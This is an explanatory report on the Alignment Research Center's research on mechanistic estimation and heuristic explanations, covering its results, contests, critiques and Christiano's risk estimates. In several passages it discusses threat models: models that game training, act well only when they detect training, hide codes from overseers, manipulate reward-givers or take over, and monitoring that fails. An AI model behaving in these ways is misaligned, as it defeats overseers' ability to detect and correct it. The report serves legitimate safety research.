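You can do the first layer by hand. In a network of width *n*, each neuron adds up *n* inputs using weights with a variance of 2/*n*, so the sum has a variance of about 2. If a quantity follows a bell curve centred on zero with variance σ<sup>2</sup>, its average after ReLU is σ/√(2π), which here is about 0.56. But the values after ReLU no longer follow a bell curve, and different neurons are now slightly correlated. The estimator accounts for this by tracking cumulants up to some order *K*, and its squared error shrinks like 1/*n*<sup>*K*</sup> as the network gets wider.

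Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method matches the accuracy of sampling while using about *n* times less computation. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, and they expect it to extend to other activation functions. They also tested ReLU networks of width 256, using the average of 2<sup>34</sup> samples (about 17 billion) as the true answer. Their best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers and by 10–100 on networks with four. On networks with eight hidden layers, the methods did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4.

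These comparisons count arithmetic operations. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (ARC, 2026) acknowledges that ARC's methods are often slower than sampling in running time, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for hardware.

The result for rare events is the most relevant to catastrophes. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a value exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, their method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. Sampling with that budget would miss such an event 99% of the time. ARC can therefore already do much better than sampling on a problem like the one-in-a-million catastrophe, but only in untrained networks.

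The narrower goal seems to have helped. ARC proposed passing cumulants through a computation in 2022, but its researchers say they found the details that make the method accurate only because they were trying to beat sampling. For example, the covariance between two different neurons shrinks as a network gets wider, but a neuron's own variance doesn't, so an approximation that works for pairs of neurons can fail badly for a single one. When Wu and colleagues removed their adjustments for cases like this, the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider.

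### Why trained networks are harder

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimator each time training changes the weights, but ARC doesn't have one yet. The current method works because low-order cumulants matter most in a wide random network. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and ARC would need a way to identify which ones the estimator should track.

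Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method is reliable only for random weights.

In 2025 ARC also studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. The researchers planned to record certain coefficients of the network during training, then calculate the average output from an infinite sum built from them. They believed they could record the coefficients, but they could calculate the sum by brute force only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. Neyman reported substantial progress but not a solution, and called the setting fairly narrow.

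Trained networks can be hard to explain even when they are tiny. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Numbers in list | Parameters | Model's accuracy | Can ARC's estimate match sampling? |
|---|---|---|---|
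| 2 | 10 | Almost 100% | Yes, it is much more efficient |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

For the 10-parameter model, the researchers divided the possible inputs into a few regions where the model behaves simply, checked each one, and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so they couldn't do the same for the 432-parameter model. They worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, holds the largest number seen before the latest input. They used what they had learned to build a larger, 99% accurate model by hand, but they couldn't turn their partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained model's accuracy. ARC would regard an estimate that matched sampling on the trained model as a major research breakthrough.

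This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a model with billions of parameters. It counts somewhat less against ARC's own plan, because the researchers worked on these models largely by hand and ultimately want an algorithm to do the work. They haven't yet shown that an algorithm would do better.

### A contest for outsiders

ARC hasn't solved the problem for random networks either. In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to estimate the outputs of random networks using limited computation. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC conceded that its methods break down as networks get deeper, but was "very confident" that they could be improved. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, so the contest also tests ARC's belief that the best methods will be mechanistic.

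The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers, and ARC thought the best entries were variants of its own algorithm combined with trained networks. The next phase went up to 32 layers. The final phase used 16 layers but made each four times as wide, at 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

ARC may learn less from the contest than the number of entries suggests. In *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant who writes as jamesrahenry surveyed the published methods. One entrant had looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the entrant's own, nearly all undocumented. ARC does offer separate prizes for algorithmic ideas, but said in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code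 written by language models.

AIcrowd had planned to announce the results on October 1, after rerunning each team's chosen entry on new networks, but the final phase stayed open until October 17. ARC and AIcrowd do not appear to have announced the winners since then. On November 12, the newest post on ARC's blog was still Winer's overview of the research.

### What is still missing

By 2026 ARC had made roughly this much progress on the five ingredients in Winer's overview:

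| Ingredient | Progress |
|---|---|
| Estimators that match sampling | Success on wide random networks and several mathematical problems |
| Tools that find structure during training and pass it to the estimators | No non-trivial case fully understood |
| A way to handle real-world inputs | Little work, but more specific questions than before |
| A definition of the behaviour to reward | Very little recent work |
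| MAD (optional) | Mostly on hold |

ARC needs tools for finding structure in trained networks. Winer's best guess is that this structure should take the form of a compressed description of the weights. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, can be described very briefly by the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. But recovering the network from that description means repeating the training, so a useful explanation might also need longer descriptions that take less time to run.

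Winer argues for collecting this information during training rather than afterwards. Most cryptographers believe that you can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless. Watching each piece of structure as it forms might avoid the problem. Winer admits that many of these ideas are half-baked, and writes in the Alignment Research Center's overview that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

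Matolcsi's empirical regularities come up again with real-world inputs. You can't work out how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework by reasoning about its weights. Winer would allow sampling here, because real-world data hasn't been adjusted to fool anyone, as a trained model may have been. For example, if you know that the inputs follow a bell curve but don't know its average, you can estimate the average from samples and then calculate the network's behaviour mechanistically. ARC has spent very little time on messier cases.

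Winer considers the definition of good behaviour the most neglected part of the agenda. An estimator needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes and can distinguish making the world better from persuading the user that it is better. Winer suspects that ARC's tools could train a model to do this if they work at all, but doesn't expect ARC to be able to test the idea for years.

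## How do ARC's researchers judge their method and their chances?

ARC's researchers still want methods that would work even in the worst case, but they have become less attached to the formal requirements they once set for explanations. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

### Too little contact with real networks?

The most detailed exchange about ARC's method took place in October 2024 in the comments under Hilton's overview. Dmitry Vaintrob, who came to the field from mathematics, liked much of the agenda but objected that Hilton's diagram made everything depend on heuristic explanations.

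Vaintrob thought such explanations were worth studying but saw only "somewhat vague associative arguments" for making them the foundation. A comparable case is Stephen Wolfram's belief that a theory of all physics can be built on cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple rules. Cellular automata may well be useful to physicists, but showing that physics should rest on them takes much stronger evidence. Vaintrob also wanted more detail. For example, an image classifier has to deal with the random-looking texture of a cat's fur, and ARC had no guess about which parts of that texture an explanation should treat as independent.

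Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC started on heuristic explanations, and said that his reply didn't fully rebut it. He listed four views about explanations, from the loosest to the strictest, and was less sure of each than of the one before:

1. Explanations should be mathematical, unlike the stories people tell about what a network is doing. Hilton was comfortable defending this.
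2. They should fit ARC's informal way of scoring an explanation by how much surprise it removes. He found this quite promising.
3. They should build on assumptions of independence. This was a reasonable best guess, but he didn't think ARC should be wedded to it.
4. They should satisfy the specific formal requirements that ARC had proposed. He thought this was probably too specific, and that ARC had focused on it too much.

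Hilton preferred mathematics to stories partly because an advanced AI system will have concepts that people have no words for. He also rejected the idea that anything as complicated as a neural network can only be analysed piecemeal, since the same reasoning would imply that an algorithm as simple as gradient descent could never produce such a network. Training builds networks step by step according to a mathematical rule, so perhaps a similar process can find explanations for them.

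He considered empirical approaches to alignment more promising overall than ARC's. But they already get far more of the field's effort, and they could all fail together if they rely on the same facts about how networks happen to behave and those facts stop being true. On this argument, ARC's approach is worth pursuing if it has a decent chance of working when the others fail, even if it isn't the most likely to work. That seems reasonable unless ARC's theory rests on a doubtful assumption of its own, as Vaintrob suspected it did.

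In a second comment, Vaintrob wrote that "math is a dance, not a hammer". Vaintrob's view was that when a piece of mathematics doesn't work, the most likely reason is that it is being applied in the wrong setting, and mathematicians should go back to simple examples. Vaintrob worried that theorists who play the builder–breaker game instead add a complication each time they hit an obstacle, as astronomers once added extra circles, called epicycles, to rescue their model of the planets. The physicists behind modern quantum field theory began with a pattern in real systems and worked out which systems shared it. Vaintrob thought that if they had tried to analyse every magnet-like system in general, they would have ended up roughly where Wolfram is.

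Vaintrob also argued that a theory can be robust without giving up every assumption. "Closed" assumptions require something exact, such as a parameter equal to zero, so a slight nudge in training breaks them. "Open" assumptions survive small changes. Only a new architecture or a big jump in complexity would break them, and researchers would notice either one. This is a good argument against treating every unknown fact about learning as equally unsafe. But someone still has to find an open assumption that real networks satisfy, and Vaintrob's candidates, which included rough symmetries and a separation between behaviour at different scales, were only guesses.

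Vaintrob conceded that Andrew Wiles and Grigori Perelman, who proved two of the most famous theorems of recent decades, had worked more like hammers, so ARC's bet wasn't necessarily a bad one. Hilton thought the two of them weren't far apart. ARC was already trying out its ideas on toy networks, though mainly to learn from the attempt and not to test assumptions about how real networks behave. He wrote that ARC should:

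- avoid getting too attached to intuitive requirements that it can't tie to a specific application
- look for concrete cases that test its intuitions, so that it soon either drops them or can convince other people
- do some research that doesn't depend on the exact form of an explanation, such as low probability estimation
- watch for ideas from other theoretical approaches, although he expected differences in intuition to make collaboration difficult.

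Hilton believed ARC was already doing all of this to some extent. Its 2025 decision to compete with sampling fits the second and third points well, since any kind of explanation can be benchmarked against sampling.

### Does the breaker win too easily?

Abram Demski defended the builder–breaker game in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) as a cooperative way to map out which plans won't work. Demski pointed out that a breaker's counterexample isn't a prediction. For example, researchers argue only that rewards alone can't rule out AI systems tampering with their own rewards, but someone who reads a lot of alignment research could easily think they are sure it will happen.

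In the comments, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) objected that players keep assuming speculative dangers until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". For example, if developers take a network that has learned by imitation and reward it for approaching diamonds, the breaker says that it might learn to model the people who give the rewards and manipulate them. Turner conjectured that the network wouldn't yet model its own training in detail, so the first rewards might attach to its concept of a diamond and leave little room for a reward-seeking motive to develop. He admitted that this might be wrong, but argued that researchers could run experiments to see which training settings lead to which result, whereas the game pushes them to abandon the simple plan and design a complicated one.

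Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument and can run the experiment as the next move, and that players who treat every counterexample as decisive are playing badly. Turner accepted that the complaint was about how people seemed to play the game. Demski admitted to a bias against experiments, because it is hard to generalise confidently from today's systems to much more capable ones.

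This defence works better for Demski's version of the game than for ARC's. Demski lets the builder argue that a failure is improbable, which ARC's worst-case assumption rules out. In the 2022 contest, ARC criticised proposals because a reporter might hide a code in its description of the dark side of the moon. Turner's objection therefore seems to describe fairly where ARC's rule can lead, though it doesn't show that the simple plans would have worked.

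Christiano has kept the part of the worst-case assumption about what training produces. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, he said ARC normally imagines that "everything conspires insofar as it can". In replies under *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that he wants methods that would likely work even if competitive training always leads to training-gaming, in which a model does whatever training is most likely to reward. He argues that people using other approaches are betting that developers can prevent training-gaming by adjusting some detail of training without making the model much less capable. He would still check any ARC algorithm against a model that is trying to fool it, including one that plays along with training because it wants to take over.

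ARC's plan works only if explanations exist and an algorithm can find them. He gives odds for both rather than assuming the worst about the mathematics.

He has also come closer to Turner's view of how the field should spend its time. In 2016 he wrote about alignment mainly as developing new methods. He now thinks he underrated scientific understanding, and that it should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort going to the most promising new methods.

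### Why Christiano thinks ARC is worth the gamble

Christiano puts the chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%. He sorts most current research into three kinds, and has a worry about each:

- Some researchers adjust training so that models generalise well. All of this work could fail together if very capable models become training-gamers however developers train them.
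- Others build monitoring and controls to stop malicious behaviour. These stop working once people can't recognise such behaviour even when somebody points it out to them.
- Others try to detect misalignment. This helps only if developers have a good response to what they find, and the first two kinds of work may not supply one.

In the bad case, this research would gain time, probably months or years. Christiano thinks delaying uncontrollable AI by four years is less likely than not, even if there is dramatic evidence of danger. He expects those years to be chaotic, with people preoccupied with immediate threats and AI systems that may still be poor at conceptual research. He therefore wants some researchers to prepare an alternative now, and considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan.

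The plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano believes is very likely. Simulated billiard balls may gather on one side of the table, or a search algorithm may succeed far more often than anyone expected, but in essentially every such case people have eventually understood why. This record might be somewhat biased, since mathematicians tend to work on things they have some hope of explaining.

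The second bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Christiano gives this less than even odds. He set out the reasoning for it on the podcast in 2023. Writing correct code takes about as much work as finding out why it is correct. Neural networks seem to be an exception because gradient descent uses an enormous amount of computation to find the network, while people look for the explanation by hand. If researchers could define an explanation precisely, gradient descent could look for that as well.

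Patel objected that explanations often have a rigid, logical structure, which is hard to reach by gradual improvement. Christiano shared some of this worry, but he said that networks do learn to reason logically through gradual improvement, so finding explanations might be about as hard as training the networks. He also stressed that ARC had no evidence about any of this. ARC now has a little evidence, and it is mixed. Its methods work well on wide random networks but have failed on the 432-parameter model in AlgZoo.

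The figure of about 10% is the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. As Christiano defines these goals, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, using methods that work for models trained on real-world data. The explanations would also have to give estimates of the quality ARC wants, including answers to questions that sampling can't settle. If the second bet had a 40% chance of being right, the overall 10% would mean that ARC had a one-in-four chance of finishing in time, given that the bet was right.

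### How much would success be worth?

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent" in relative terms, and gives the example of a reduction from 20% to 19.6%.

You can work out roughly what this implies. Let *r* be the share of takeover risk that success would remove, and *c* the share of ARC's chance of success that would disappear if ARC didn't do its work now. The most ambitious goals then account for a relative reduction of about 0.1 × *r* × *c*. Christiano's 2% also includes smaller ways in which ARC might help, so:

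0.1 × *r* × *c* ≤ 0.02, which means *r* × *c* ≤ 0.2.

For example, if success would remove half the risk, *c* can be at most 40%. This assumes the risk is about the same in the cases where ARC succeeds as in the others. Christiano says only that success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that doing the work now "significantly" raises the chance of success. Both are compatible with a product of 0.2, but he gives no number for either, so nobody can check the most important part of the calculation. Still, the claim is fairly modest, because it doesn't require success to eliminate the risk or ARC to be the only group that could succeed.

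Christiano also thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6–12 months, by about early to mid-2027. He doesn't say what result would settle the matter, but he offers a partial test in the comments, where he says ARC is prepared to give up on a method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

One reader claimed to have already explained AlgZoo's 432-parameter model with a private tool that calculated the model's accuracy from its weights. According to the reader's summary, the result agrees with a sampled estimate to six decimal places. Sampling would need more than a hundred billion inputs to be that precise, so the tool may have just sorted the errors in one sample, which wouldn't meet ARC's standard.

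### What readers objected to

The longest argument under Christiano's announcement was about the 20–30% figure. A reader objected that current models already aren't aligned, so it makes little sense to ask whether the methods behind them will scale. Christiano explained that by "break down" he means that developers can't get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He wrote that existing systems won't take over and that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do.

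In the other 70–80% of cases, existing methods could work in principle, but a takeover might still happen because developers apply them badly. Someone who wants to reduce the risk could work on improving how developers apply them instead, and Christiano acknowledged that this is one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. The reader remained unconvinced, and described most current alignment work as building training exercises vaguely associated with good behaviour. Christiano thought such changes were more likely to help than the reader did, but didn't think it was worth arguing about.

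Another reader asked how the overall chance of takeover could be only 20–30% if there were so many ways to fail. Christiano answered that a takeover isn't certain even when existing methods fail, because people might find new methods or agree not to build uncontrollable AI. The two figures are similar by coincidence.

Some readers questioned whether success would help with alignment at all. One argued that alignment can't be found inside a model because it depends on what people meant and on the situation. Even someone who understood the computation completely couldn't tell from it whether the model had served anyone's purposes. This seems right, and ARC has recently done little on the related problem of defining good behaviour.

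Someone else asked why a model couldn't learn to game the explanation, as it might game an ordinary test. Christiano replied that a model that would later behave badly can behave perfectly throughout training, so a score based only on behaviour can't distinguish it from a good one. A score that uses an explanation can penalise the reasoning that would lead to the bad behaviour. In the 2023 interview he had considered a model that behaves well because it checks whether it is in training. Any correct explanation of its good behaviour has to include that check, so the explanation fails when the check gives a different result. The argument is strong if ARC can find the correct explanation, but Christiano thinks the chance that this is feasible is below 50%.

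For a chess program, the kind of explanation he hopes for would let you predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than it takes to play the games. If the program were no longer playing to win, the predicted chance of victory would fall. The explanation wouldn't give a description that a person could read.

One reader dismissed the plan as a bet on P=NP, the conjecture that any answer that is easy to check is also easy to find. The response was that ARC might well fail, but for reasons unrelated to P=NP. Another reader warned that compact explanations of how AI systems think could help developers build more capable ones. That would be a drawback even if the plan worked, and Christiano's estimate of a 2% reduction doesn't list it separately.

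### Have the odds fallen?

Christiano has given several estimates, mostly for different goals. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session in spring 2021, he gave even odds that it is possible to develop an alignment algorithm that looks on paper as if it should work. He thought most people around him were far more doubtful. On the podcast in 2023, he put the chance of "best case success" at 10–20%, with a higher chance of useful intermediate results.

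| Year | Estimate | What it refers to | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, *My research methodology* | 25–50% | Finding a strategy with no plausible story of failure | None |
| 2021, *AMA* | About 50% | Such an algorithm being possible for powerful AI | None |
| 2023, Dwarkesh Podcast | 10–20% | Explanations that work for every use ARC has in mind | None |
| 2026, *Returning to ARC* | About 10% | ARC's most ambitious goals | Before superhuman AI makes ARC's labour obsolete |

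Only the last two estimates are close enough to compare. The 2026 figure is at the bottom of the earlier range, but it also has a time limit, which would lower the estimate even if Christiano's view of the mathematics hadn't changed. The goals also aren't identical. The comparison therefore doesn't show that he has lost confidence in the research, though there is no sign that four years of work on explanations have made him much more confident.

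His view of the time limit may have changed more. In his September 2026 statement on joining the OpenAI board, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In November he told Patel that the risk of a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He may not have revised his estimate much, because 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1% by ratio. He added that the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions.

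He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. According to Patel, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution as they improve. In *Returning to ARC*, by contrast, he was reluctant to rely on future researchers and their AI systems to find the answer.

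His time is also limited. The OpenAI Foundation confirms that he sits on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI, and that he is a non-voting observer on the board of the company the foundation controls. When he returned to ARC, he was also spending one day a week at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ARC hopes to make up some time by automating its research as quickly as possible.
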